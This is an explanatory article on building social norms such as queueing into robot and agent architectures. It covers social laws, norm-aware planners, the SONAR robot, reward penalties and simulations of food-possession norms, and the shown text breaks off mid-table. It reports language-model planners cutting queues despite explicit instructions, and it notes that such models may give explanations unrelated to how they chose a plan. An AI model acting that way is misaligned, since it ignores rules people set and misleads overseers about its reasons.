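# Social norms in robot architectures and their effects on cooperation

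## What a social norm is for a machine

A social norm is a standard of behaviour that a group shares, expects of its members and usually backs with approval or disapproval. Examples include queueing at a counter, leaving other people's belongings alone and asking before helping someone who may not want help. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build such standards into artificial agents, meaning robots and programs that perceive their surroundings, pursue goals without step-by-step instructions and deal with other agents or with people. They do so because an agent that shares a space with others, such as a delivery robot in a hospital lobby, can complete its task in ways that those others find objectionable.

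An agent's architecture specifies which parts of its decision-making system take in information, which weigh the options, and which one chooses the action. The simplest architectures choose actions based only on goals, while in a norm-governed architecture norms also help determine what the agent does. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a norm-governed architecture using characters from a children's story. Pinocchio, who will do anything that earns a reward, represents a learning agent, and Jiminy Cricket, who advises him on right and wrong, represents a separate component that supervises it.

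### A robot that could cut the queue

Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel from a counter where three people are waiting, and there is room to roll past them. Its goal, set by its user, is to collect the parcel. The queueing norm concerns how it does so, and the robot can achieve the goal while breaking the norm. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated everyday scenes, scores the two separately. In one task, an agent has to fetch a toy from a pickup point where people stand in line. The agent achieves the goal if it gets the toy, but keeps the norm only if it first goes to the back of the queue.

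Three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) planned the agent's actions in 150 trials for each wording of the instruction. When the instruction named only the errand, they respected the queue in 9.3% of trials. This rose to 35.3% with a broad reminder that named the kind of norm but not the rule, and to 32.0% with an explicit instruction not to cut in line. The last two figures differ by only five trials, which is too few to show that either wording works better. In every trial where a model respected the queue, it also completed its errand of getting the toy.

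A railing that admits one visitor at a time would also keep the robot in line, but as a physical constraint rather than a norm. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), a volume on systems of interacting agents whose behaviour is affected by norms, illustrates the difference with public transport. Ticket barriers in a metro station are meant to make fare-dodging impossible, while a train with open doors and an inspector leaves passengers free to dodge the fare and risk the penalty. Someone could still break through a barrier, but where nobody could conceivably break a rule, the idea of a norm is unnecessary. Barriers can block a forbidden act, but they cannot make an autonomous agent perform a required one, such as moving up when the line moves.

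Designers also build safety limits into the machine, such as a top speed, a maximum gripping force, and a minimum distance from people. These limits apply whether or not anyone nearby shares them or has heard of them. A rule that the robot may not come within half a metre of a person happens to stop it from cutting into a tightly packed line, but where people stand two metres apart, it can cut in without breaking any safety rule.

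The queueing norm, by contrast, depends on people following it. If everybody at the counter stops queueing and crowds round, the norm lapses there, while the half-metre limit still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes the same point with the example of a large group of thieves joining an honest community. In time people stop expecting honesty of one another, and the norm of honesty probably disappears as a result.

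Conventions are harder to separate from norms, because they also rest on what people expect of each other. Which side of the road to drive on is a convention, since anyone who expects the others to keep left has every reason to keep left too. The philosopher Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that conventions do not conflict with self-interest, whereas social norms often require people to accept a loss or give up a benefit. A robot would only cause collisions by driving down the wrong side of a corridor, but it would save time by cutting a queue.

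In Bicchieri's terms, a queue involves both a convention and a social norm. Its shape is a convention, because people care little whether they line up along the wall or in a zigzag so long as they all do the same. Only waiting one's turn is a social norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *NormGym*, a simulated world in which a newcomer has to work out a community's unstated rule. They call queues in zigzags, staircases and L-shapes norms, because a public sanction follows every breach.

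A norm is also more than a regularity in behavior. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but Bicchieri points out that they would do so whatever they expected of others, so the habit is not a social norm. Prohibitions pose a further difficulty for a machine that learns by watching, because when people obey them there is nothing to see. A robot that has observed a thousand orderly queues without seeing anyone push in cannot tell from that alone whether a norm forbids it or nobody has happened to try.

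### Obligation, prohibition, permission and sanction

Norms that guide action take three basic forms. An obligation states what an agent must do (join at the tail), a prohibition what it must not do (step in ahead of others), and a permission what it may do (leave the line). Alcaraz sets out how each translates into the others in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties. Write O for obligation, F for prohibition, P for permission and ¬ for "not":

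- F p ↔ O ¬p
- P p ↔ ¬O ¬p

A norm that forbids pushing in obliges everyone not to push in, and an agent may do anything it has no obligation to refrain from. Many norms also apply only under a condition. The prohibition F(push in | others are waiting) applies only while there is a line, and a permission can make an exception to it, perhaps for a robot taking blood to an operating theatre.

The robot must also recognise what counts as pushing in. Philosophers call rules of the form "A counts as B in context C" constitutive norms. In Alcaraz's example, walking out of a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager. A robot can detect the walking out with a camera, but it needs the rule to classify the act as stealing.

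Compliance means acting as the applicable norm requires, whatever the motive. A sanction is a penalty or sign of disapproval that an agent receives for breaking the norm. Bicchieri notes that the sanctions behind social norms among people are informal, ranging from gossip to open censure and ostracism, while formal penalties belong to the law. In NormGym, the sanction is a deduction from the offender's reward and a red cross that marks it for one time step, visible to the other agents.

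Researchers disagree on several points about norms, including whether they need sanctions at all. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. Bicchieri's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, rests instead on people's beliefs that enough others conform (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to conform (normative expectations). The second belief may or may not be accompanied by the threat of a sanction. Andrighetto and colleagues think complete consensus on a definition is impossible because so many disciplines use the word "norm" and people use it loosely in everyday speech.

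The choice of definition can affect what a machine learns. If everyone at a counter queues and expects everyone else to, but nobody ever rebukes an offender, the group has a norm on Bicchieri's account but not on the NormGym definition. A robot that learned only from rebukes would not learn to queue there.

### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why a convention, unlike a norm, largely sustains itself. Two robots that meet in a corridor face a coordination problem. They pass smoothly if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they block each other.

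Two robots that use the same counter day after day face a social dilemma. If both wait their turn, service runs well. If one pushes in while the other waits, the pusher does best and the waiter worst. If both push in, they jam the counter and do worse than if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each robot gains by defecting, here by pushing in, but both lose if both defect. Waiting is cooperation, which means acting so that the group does better even when another act would benefit the individual more. A robot that pushes in while others wait is a free-rider, because it benefits from their compliance without complying itself.

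The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the first robot's rank first. The two counter columns use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rankings for Bicchieri's theory.

| Choices | Corridor (A = left, B = right) | Counter without a norm (A = wait, B = push in) | Counter with a norm (A = wait, B = push in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First A, second B | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
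| First B, second A | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Both choose B | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

In the corridor, a robot only needs to know which side the other will take, so a painted arrow would be enough. At the counter, this kind of knowledge does not help without a norm, because pushing in beats waiting whether the other waits (4 against 3) or pushes in (2 against 1). Both therefore push in and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting.

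A norm that solves this problem has to change what each party prefers. According to Bicchieri, people come to prefer waiting to pushing in if they expect the others to wait and believe the others expect the same of them. The result, shown in the right-hand column, is again a coordination game. It is now stable for both parties to wait, but it is also stable for both to push in, and anyone who expects the others to push in has reason to go back to doing so.

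Sanctions can produce a similar change. Suppose the numbers in the no-norm column are amounts, and any robot that pushes in has 1.5 deducted. Pushing in against a robot that waits then yields 2.5, less than the 3 for waiting, and pushing in against one that also pushes in yields 0.5, less than the 1 for waiting. Waiting is therefore best whatever the other robot does. But somebody has to impose the deduction. If only robots that wait object, a robot that pushes in among other pushers faces no deduction, and universal pushing is stable again. Objecting also takes effort, and each bystander would rather leave it to someone else, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a second-order public goods problem.

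In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno (2016) surveys theories that treat norms as devices for selecting one stable outcome among several. He doubts that pure rational-choice theory can fully explain why norms motivate people. A robot has no motive to follow a norm unless its designer or training supplies one.

### Rewards and policies

The usual mathematical frame for supplying it is the Markov decision process, a model of choice. Alcaraz lists its parts: the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward, a number attached to each step. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The best policy collects the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities at first can look for that policy by trial and error, which is called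 reinforcement learning.

Suppose the parcel is worth 10 to the robot at the counter, each of the three people ahead takes one time step, and each step of delay reduces the reward by a tenth. The robot earns 10 if it pushes in at once and 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, if it waits its turn. The best policy is to push in, because the reward includes no term for the queue.

Li and colleagues add the missing term. In NormGym the newcomer's reward at each step is

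R = R_task − λω

where R_task is the reward for the task, ω is 1 if the newcomer incurs a sanction at that step and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the penalty. If a sanction is certain, waiting becomes the better policy for the parcel robot once λ exceeds 2.71. If people object only half the time, λ must exceed 5.42. And if the parcel is worth 100 instead of 10, both thresholds rise tenfold. A norm that enters the calculation as a price is one that a valuable enough errand can outbid. Alcaraz objects to such trade-offs on the ground that compliance with a norm is an obligation and not a negotiable preference.

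The formula also doesn't specify what the norm is. The newcomer in NormGym has to infer it only from how the others behave and who receives a red cross. The best language model that Li and colleagues tested finished the task without breaking the norm (joint success) in 55.3% of test episodes.

*Socially Intelligent Mission Assistant*, a US Air Force Academy project on robot teammates by Sanders-Oseguera, Soukhamneut and colleagues, states that norms in human groups coordinate behaviour, make it predictable, restrain self-interest and foster cohesion. How far this applies to groups that include machines has to be tested by experiment, which raises three questions. How do norms affect cooperation among agents, and solidarity in teams of people and robots, meaning the degree to which members share an understanding of their goals and consider each other's interests and abilities? How much do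 norms reduce task efficiency, meaning how much of the task an agent achieves for the time and resources it uses? And what does an agent do when the best way to reach its goal, or every way, breaks a norm?

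## How norms are built into an agent's decisions

A robot approaching a parcel counter goes through roughly the same stages whatever its design. Its sensors register shapes and sounds, and its software turns them into a description of the scene: a counter, three people, a gap beside them. It then works out which actions are possible, chooses one and moves. A norm can enter at almost any of these stages. Some designers delete the forbidden action before the robot starts work. Others leave the action available but label it as forbidden, assign it a penalty, or state the norm in the instructions to a language model.

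### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes deleting actions in advance. It considers places where many people each program their own robot, such as a Stanford building that was to house about a hundred robots. No single programmer could plan for every encounter there, and robots that negotiated at every meeting would get little else done. If all the programmers agree beforehand that robots keep to the right, the robots avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

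Formally, a social law is a list of pairs (a, φ), where a is an action and φ is a condition under which nobody may perform it. The queueing norm becomes the pair (move to the counter, someone who arrived earlier is still waiting). When the robot plans its route, its software removes every action whose condition holds and searches the rest, so pushing in is never an option.

Such a law can easily forbid too much. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent collisions but also stop deliveries. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore define focal states, the situations an agent may need to move between, such as standing at the door and holding the parcel. They call a law useful if an agent can obey it and still have a plan that is certain to take it from any focal state to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The rule "Let anyone else who is waiting go first" fails this test because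 two robots that arrive together will each wait for the other forever. "Let anyone who arrived earlier go first" passes, provided it also settles ties and customers leave once they have their parcels.

The worked example uses a grid of n rows and n columns, which could stand for the aisles of a warehouse. At each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they are on the same point. New destinations arrive at random times. Starting again after a stop takes extra time and energy.

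If the robots cannot sense each other, one workable law requires them all to move constantly along a single closed route that passes through every point. They don't collide because they all advance together. But on a 100 by 100 grid the route has 10,000 points, so a robot whose destination is one point behind it has to travel 9,999 steps to get there.

Robots that can detect a neighbour one point away can do much better under a second law:

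1. A coarser grid of one-way streets lies over the original one. Robots move right on its odd rows and left on its even rows, down its odd columns and up its even ones.
2. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
3. A robot may switch between rows and columns only a small, fixed number of times before it turns into the block that contains its destination.
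4. Inside the block, it follows a set sequence of entry, pause, crossing and exit, which still allows it to reach any point there.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents all collisions. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes t + 2n steps, plus a remainder that becomes negligible relative to n as the grid grows. A trip to a destination about n steps away therefore takes three times as long as it would on an empty grid, or about 300 steps on the 100-by-100 grid, ignoring the remainder. Long trips use hardly any extra energy, since a waiting robot can switch off its engine. The result assumes that there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. For more crowded grids, they give a law that sends every robot around a shared circuit. This guarantees that a robot can reach any single destination within 4n steps, though a robot with several errands may need more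 than one lap.

They wrote these laws by hand, and they proved that having a computer derive a useful law from a description of the agents and their focal states is an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but every known method for finding one has a running time that, in the worst case, grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a problem about laws. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each clause becomes a step that the agent has to get through, and the agent can use the action "x" to do so only if the law forbids the action "not x". A law that lets the agent reach the end therefore solves the puzzle, so any fast way to find such laws would also solve all puzzles of this kind quickly.

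Designers need to compute a law only once, before the robots start work, which makes the difficulty less of an obstacle. The problem also becomes tractable for agents made up of a few components, such as location and arm position, each of which depends on only a handful of laws.

Many different laws may be useful for the same set of agents. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible, so that they have the most freedom to change their behaviour when their abilities or goals change. By this standard, a law that only fixes the order of service at a service counter is preferable to one that also makes everybody stand on a painted line.

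All these results depend on every agent obeying. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how vulnerable their societies are to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that when agents come from different designers, some laws may look irrational to some of them. The parcel counter is such a case, since a robot that pushes in while the others wait does best. A company that put a robot there would have a reason to leave the law out of the robot's software.

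### Norms that an agent can break

An agent can reason about whether to comply with a norm only if the forbidden action is among its options, just as Andrighetto and colleagues' railway inspector makes sense only if passengers can travel without a ticket. *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) presents an architecture of this sort for software that carries out business contracts. Obligations give a NoA agent a motive to act, prohibitions restrict what it does, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities.

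The agent has a library of ready-made plans, each with a list of the effects it will have. Suppose that the robot's user has obliged it to obtain the parcel. The agent first collects every plan that would achieve this, here "wait at the tail" and "drive past the line". It then tests each plan against its norms. Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, define a plan p as consistent if

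p ∉ T_F and S_F ∩ effects(p) = ∅ and S_O ∩ neg_effects(p) = ∅

T_F is the set of forbidden actions, S_F the set of forbidden states, and S_O the set of states the agent is obliged to bring about. The plan must not be a forbidden action, produce a forbidden state, or undo anything the agent is obliged to achieve. Driving past the line violates the second condition if the norms forbid being ahead of someone who came earlier.

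NoA keeps a plan that would break a norm, but labels it inconsistent. It also labels the obligation the plan is meant to fulfil. The obligation to get the parcel is strongly consistent if every plan for fulfilling it avoids breaking a norm, as when nobody is at the counter. It is weakly consistent if at least one plan does, such as waiting in line. It is inconsistent if no plan does, perhaps because another rule bars robots from standing in the line. The agent considers these labels when deciding what to do, and may follow its norms or break them. BOID, a related design, instead ranks obligations against desires and other attitudes in a fixed order.

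Kollingbaum and colleagues illustrate the inconsistent case with a research institute that has promised to analyse some data for a company. The contract forbids the institute to disclose the data or exceed the budget. One computing service is free but makes its users publish their data, and the other keeps data private but costs more than the budget allows, so every way of doing the analysis breaks the contract. The labels show the two parties which changes would help: a narrower prohibition, a more broadly worded obligation, or a permission that overrides the ban in this case. With social laws, by contrast, the designer tries to rule out such conflicts beforehand. Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure this even in simple scenarios, so the agent has to be able to keep working when norms conflict.

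A NoA agent receives its norms already written in a formal language. An agent built on EMIL-A, a design from a European research project on how norms emerge, must first work out whether a norm exists. It gathers evidence from what others do and, above all, from their statements that an action is required or wrong. If someone says "you have to queue here", the agent treats the rule as a possible norm. Once it has enough further evidence, it believes the norm is in force. The agent can therefore learn of prohibitions that it could not detect by watching alone.

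Once an EMIL-A agent believes in the norm, a separate component decides whether to adopt it as a goal. The agent then weighs that goal against its others before forming an intention to act. The robot can therefore know that people queue at this counter and still not join the queue, either because it never adopted the norm or because another goal took priority.

Agents that can choose to disobey norms complicate enforcement because they may disobey for different reasons. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an enforcement system that monitors behaviour, assesses the type of disobedience, and then chooses a response. The system penalises some violations but also logs them as a sign that the norm may need reform. It also penalises trolls, but excludes their violations from the reform process.

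### Norms in robot systems

A software agent can receive "others are waiting" as an input, but a robot has to infer it from camera images and also decide exactly how to move its wheels and arms in response. Three robot systems handle these problems quite differently.

A group at Tufts University added norms to DIARC, a robot architecture that already handled vision, navigation and spoken language. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a kitchen robot that is asked, "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" One component turns the request into a script for finding an object, picking it up and bringing it. Another applies rules about what objects can be used for. The rule that a sharp-edged object in a kitchen can cut has a confidence of at least 0.8. The robot has a confidence of 0.95 that the knife it sees has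 a sharp edge, and of 1 that it is in a kitchen. Its confidence that the knife will do is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.95 × 1, or 0.76.

Before each action, the robot checks whether people would find it acceptable by comparing the scene with others in its memory. For example, it rates walking up behind someone with a knife as most similar to a surprise attack with a baseball bat (a score of 0.4465), then to a surprise with a bouquet of flowers (0.4285), and least similar to carrying a hot saucepan past people while warning them (0.2910). The closest match is a moral violation, so the robot changes its script to warn the person. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead. If no change leads to an acceptable match, the procedure ends in an error.

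The queueing robot could use the same method. It might match its plan to roll past three people to a remembered scene of somebody barging on to a bus, then revise the plan and join the back of the queue. But the method uses only the closest match, and in the kitchen example the scene with the bat scored just 0.018 higher than the scene with the flowers. If the flowers had scored higher, the robot would have approached silently with the knife. Sarathy and colleagues present the design in a position paper with this one worked example, and report no trial with a physical robot or with people.

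**Institutions.** *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) describes norms without reference to any particular robot. It defines an institution as a set of roles, actions and artifacts (the objects involved), together with the norms that connect them. A queue, for example, could have the roles of customer and clerk, the actions of waiting and collecting, a counter as an artifact, and the norm that customers collect in order of arrival.

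A second step, called grounding, ties the institution to a real place. For example, a particular robot counts as a customer, a particular desk as the counter, and closing the gripper as collecting. The software checks that each agent is physically capable of its role's obligations and that each role has the right number of agents. A planner then treats the norms as constraints on when, where and with which object each behaviour happens, and looks for a trajectory, meaning a full course of events over time, that satisfies every norm.

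Tomic and colleagues use a sale as an example. A small humanoid robot gives a woman called Sally some cash, and she gives it a battery. In a second version, she hands back cash instead. The software rejects this version because the institution requires the seller to hand over the goods, which in this sale are a battery.

Tomic and colleagues also ran the system on real robots in a children's game. A runner has to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word that begins with each, while a catcher gives chase. Two robots played first. To let a child take over as runner, the researchers only had to change the line that assigned the roles, not the norms of the game. This shows that the framework can control physical robots, but they report no measurements of how well the robots played or what the child thought of it. The framework also handles only one institution at a time. They note that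 a game played in a school is subject to the school's norms too, and leave such combinations to later work.

**SONAR.** The third system has had the most thorough test with people. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) starts from the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent holds beliefs about the world, has goals, and commits to plans for some of them. It adds fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be true to a degree. For example, a distance of two metres may be "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2. This suits social norms because people say "don't stand too close" rather than "stay 1.2 metres away".

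SONAR works in a loop:

1. Several small programs process the camera images, speech and other signals, and another combines their results every 0.2 seconds.
2. Fuzzy rules give the scene a social meaning. At a medium distance, for instance, a situation is very likely to be social, and at a low distance personal.
3. The main reasoning program works out which obligations and prohibitions apply. It uses them to set goals, such as greeting a person who has come within social distance, and to select plans.
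4. Further rules adjust how the robot acts, such as how loudly it speaks.

At the counter, SONAR would need a rule that several people standing in a row count as a queue, a prohibition on passing them, and perhaps a rule for how much space to leave behind the last person.

The researchers put SONAR on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and had 25 adults at a Dutch university each talk to it twice. The robot used SONAR's norms in one conversation and ran as a plain chatbot with the same language model in the other. The participants had to greet the robot, put on a captain's hat, tell it a secret, show interest in an object and say goodbye. The robot with norms responded as intended in 77% of cases on average, from 52% for noticing the object to 100% for the hat.

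Despite that perfect score, the robot's rule was flawed. It was supposed to make the robot deferential when speaking to a captain, but it fired whenever the camera detected the hat. The robot became deferential at the wrong moment 11 times, sometimes while the hat was still lying on the table. A queueing robot with an equally crude rule would line up behind three people who were only chatting near the counter.

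The extra reasoning slowed replies only slightly, from an average of 1.53 seconds for the chatbot to 1.87 seconds for the robot with norms, but the delays varied much more and some participants left before the robot had said goodbye. People rated the behaviour of the robot with norms as more appropriate, the largest difference in the questionnaires. The detailed results show no significant difference in trust, although the paper's abstract reports higher trust. The norms alone may not explain the better ratings, because this version of the robot also asked questions and started topics by itself, while the chatbot only replied.

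Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad switched off SONAR's learning for these conversations and tested that learning in a simulation. They gave a robot rules such as "keep a low voice in situations of duty" without telling it what people in an imaginary society considered low. After ten observations of a type of situation, the robot shifted its boundaries for "low", "medium" and "high" towards what it had seen. Its errors soon fell to a small fraction of their initial size, even when it misread one situation in five. The robot could learn what the words in its rules meant but could not learn new rules.

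### A norm as a penalty

A designer who trains a robot by reinforcement learning can leave out explicit norms and penalize violations instead. Li and colleagues' formula, for example, subtracts λ from the task reward at every step that brings a sanction. During training, the robot tries out actions and uses the reward from each to update its estimate of what that action is worth in a given state. At the counter, it then picks the action with the highest estimate. Pushing in remains an available action, and the norm is represented only by that action's lower estimate.

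How large λ has to be depends on the queue. The parcel robot's threshold of 2.71 applies to three people and a certain sanction. With the parcel still worth 10, k people ahead and a probability q that pushing in draws a sanction, waiting is the better policy if

λ > 10(1 − 0.9^k) / q

If a sanction is certain, the threshold rises to 3.44 for four people and 6.51 for ten. A robot trained with λ = 3 would wait behind three people but push past four. A λ of 10 is enough for a queue of any length, but only if sanctions are certain and parcels are worth no more than 10. No penalty is large enough when nobody is there to object, because q is then zero.

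Setting λ extremely high can instead make the robot give up its task. Suppose the robot has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging where the line ends and incurring a sanction as it joins. Waiting behind three people is then worth 7.29 − 0.1λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 72.9. Above that value, the best policy is to stay away from the counter and never fetch the parcel. One way to avoid this dilemma is to add a normative supervisor, a separate component that blocks forbidden actions whatever the learned policy selects.

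The formula's advantage over the designs with explicit rules is that the robot can learn the norm from sanctions alone, so nobody has to write it down.

### Language models as planners

Large language models let designers state a norm in plain words. The model receives a text containing the task, a description of the scene and a list of actions the robot can take, such as "go to" and "pick up". It writes a plan, and other software turns each line into movement. The model then receives a new description of the scene for the next step.

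A designer can state a norm in the model's instructions ("do not cut in line"), or the model can learn it in training from descriptions of people who queue and people who complain about those who don't. Learning norms in training is promising because no engineer could list all the norms of a hospital lobby. But neither method guarantees that the plan will follow the norm. An instruction only makes some plans more likely than others, and in the NormAct trials the planners cut in line about two times in three even when explicitly instructed not to.

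The SONAR experiment tested a language model on a Nao robot with and without explicit norms. Both versions used a small model from before 2023 that had learned from discussions on Reddit. The plain chatbot spoke the model's sentences unfiltered. Six participants described it in terms such as uncooperative, aggressive or sarcastic, and one found it inappropriate because it agreed with objectionable ideas. In the other version, explicit rules decided when the robot should speak, on what topic and in what manner, and the model only supplied the words. Designers can divide the work the same way with today's far more capable models. For example, a language model could propose a plan for the parcel errand, and a checker like that of Tomic and colleagues could reject it if it breaks a norm.

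### How the designs compare

| Design | Can the agent knowingly break a norm? | How does a new norm get in? | What reasons can it give? | What does it guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social law | No | Designers work out a new law | The law that rules an action out | Every goal stays within reach, if all agents obey |
| NoA | Yes | Someone adds it to the agent's list | The norms that each plan would break | Correct labels, if the plans list their effects correctly |
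| EMIL-A | Yes | The agent infers it from others | Its beliefs about the norm and its own goals | Nothing about conduct |
| Tufts architecture | No; it looks for another plan or stops | It stores new example scenes | The most similar scene | Nothing beyond its examples |
| Institutions | No | Designers edit the institution | The constraint that a plan fails | The plan satisfies every norm, if the model of the scene is right |
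| SONAR | No | Designers write the rule, and the robot can tune its terms | Its current beliefs and active rules | Nothing proved |
| Reward penalty | Yes, at a price | More training | Only expected rewards | Compliance by the best policy, if λ is large enough |
| Language model | Yes | A sentence in the instruction | Fluent reasons of uncertain accuracy | Nothing |

If the hospital replaces its line with numbered tickets, the language model needs one new sentence. NoA needs one new norm, but its plans must also list tickets among their effects, or the test will miss violations. The learning robot keeps standing behind people who are no longer in a line until enough sanctions have changed its estimates. Designers who rely on a social law have the most work, because they must show again that every robot can still reach the counter.

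The designs that adapt most easily offer the weakest guarantees. This is partly unavoidable, because a proof covers only the norms and actions that the designer wrote down, not norms added later. Guarantees are also in tension with the freedom to violate norms. If fire breaks out and the way to the exit leads past the front of the line, a robot without the option of passing people is stuck unless someone foresaw the case. A NoA agent can go past and still have a record of which norm it broke. The robot with a penalty will go past if escaping is worth more than λ, but it will also push in for a sufficiently valuable parcel.

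The reasons a machine gives for an action differ in how closely they match how it chose that action. The Nao with SONAR could state its beliefs on command, and its rules had used those same beliefs to select the action. A language model can explain far more naturally why it waited, but it generates that explanation as it does any other text, and nothing ensures that the reasons it gives are the ones that shaped the plan.

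Even the strongest guarantee applies only to the robot's description of the scene. A planner can prove that its route passes nobody in the queue and still make the robot cut in line if the camera has missed a child at the end or mistaken the last person for a passer-by.

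## Simulated groups with and without a norm of possession

A robot that waits its turn gives up something it could have had. Designers accept this because they expect the group to gain more than the robot loses. Their argument has two premises:

1. The norm forbids acts that cost the rest of the group more than they bring the agent that does them.
2. Every agent complies.

If both hold, the group should do better with the norm than without it, unless compliance wastes time or energy in some other way. Conte and Castelfranchi (1995) tested this in a simulation with one simple norm, which forbids taking food from its owner. Other researchers have since rebuilt the simulation several times, and their versions show how much the results depend on the details of the program.

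### The rules of the simulation

*Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (Hales, 2002) describes a version with 50 agents and 25 food items on a 10-by-10 grid. Opposite edges of the grid join, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Each agent starts with 40 units of energy, or "strength", and dies if it runs out. Eating a food item adds 20 units and moving one cell uses 1. An attack takes 4 units from the attacker and 4 from the victim.

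An agent can see the four neighbouring cells and smell food up to two cells away. On its turn it takes the first of these options that is open to it:

1. Deal with the food in its own cell.
2. Move to free food that it can see.
3. Move towards food that it can smell.
4. Attack a neighbour that is holding food, if its attack rule allows this.
5. Move at random, or stay put if it is boxed in.

A meal takes several turns, because the agent has to pick the food up and prepare it before eating. An attacker stronger than the eater takes the food and starts the meal from the beginning. When an agent finishes an item, a new one appears in a random cell, so there are always 25 items.

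The agents differ only in their attack rule. Blind agents attack any neighbour that holds food. Strategic agents attack only if the neighbour is not stronger than they are. Normative agents also check who owns the food, and leave the neighbour alone if it is the owner. Each food item belongs to the agent nearest to it when it appears, so an agent can end up eating food that another agent owns, and the norm does not protect an agent that does so. In the versions before Hales's, normative agents checked ownership but not strength.

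The first premise is true by design. A successful attack moves 20 units of food from the victim to the thief, and each agent burns 4 units in the fight, so the thief gains 16 units and the victim loses 24. As with Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws, a normative agent also cannot choose to break the norm. The simulation therefore shows how compliance affects a group, but not why an agent would comply.

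### When everyone follows the same rule

The table shows the results for groups in which all 50 agents had the same attack rule. Each figure is an average over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds. The 1998 column comes from *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998), in which the original designers and a colleague reran their model. The other columns come from independent versions of the model in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (Saam and Harrer, 1999) and *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* (Staller and Petta, 2001), and from another by Hales. Strength is the average per agent at the end of a run, although Hales calls it a total. Inequality is the standard deviation of strength among the agents, which measures how far they typically are from the average.

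| Measure and attack rule | 1998 | 1999 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength: blind | 4,287 | 4,848 | 4,027 | 3,863 |
| Strength: strategic | 4,727 | 5,962 | 4,656 | 4,134 |
| Strength: normative | 5,585 | 7,405 | 5,958 | 4,451 |
| Inequality: blind | 1,443 | 1,690 | 1,723 | 1,652 |
| Inequality: strategic | 1,775 | 1,967 | 1,823 | 1,880 |
| Inequality: normative | 604 | 404 | 418 | 479 |
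| Attacks: blind | 9,235 | 14,134 | 9,245 | 15,943 |
| Attacks: strategic | 4,634 | 5,798 | 4,684 | 5,120 |
| Attacks: normative | 3,018 | 1,809 | 1,474 | 940 |

In all four versions, the normative groups were the strongest and most equal and fought the least. The versions differ in several programming details, so this is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on them. In the original, for example, all agents acted at once and several could attack the same eater together, while in Hales's version the program picked one agent at a time at random.

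The size of the benefit is much less certain. Normative groups were 18% stronger than strategic ones in the 1998 run, 8% stronger in Hales's version and 28% stronger in Staller and Petta's. Staller and Petta point out that the absolute figures in the 1995 chapter were much lower than both theirs and those of 1998, and nobody has explained why.

Less fighting is only part of the reason for the benefit. In the 1998 run, the normative group fought 1,616 fewer times than the strategic group. At 8 units per fight, that saved each agent about 259 units, less than a third of the 858 it gained. Much of the rest probably came from fewer interrupted meals, since new food appears only after somebody has eaten the old. But in Hales's version, fewer fights saved each agent 669 units, more than the 317 it gained, so the normative agents must have lost energy elsewhere, perhaps by searching for food when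 a strategic agent would have stolen it.

Staller and Petta also tested agents that complied only some of the time. Each agent had a hunger equal to 8,000 minus its current strength, and robbed owners only while its hunger exceeded its concern for the norm. With that concern set at 7,000, all the agents robbed each other until they reached a strength of about 1,000, then complied. Full compliance had increased strength and reduced inequality compared with blind attack. Partial compliance achieved about 70% of that increase but only about a quarter of that reduction. The norm protects the possessions of strong and weak agents alike, and some agents were already much stronger than others when they began to comply.

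### When only half the group complies

The second premise, that every agent complies, is much harder to defend. In another experiment, half the agents were normative and half strategic. In the earlier results that Hales reproduces, the normative agents ended with an average strength of 2,634 and the strategic agents with 5,897. In his own version, the averages were 2,800 and 5,384. The strategic agents were free-riders, since they could rob owners who would not rob them in return.

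Together with the results for uniform groups, these figures have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma at the parcel counter:

| An agent's situation | Earlier results | Hales's version |
|---|---|---|
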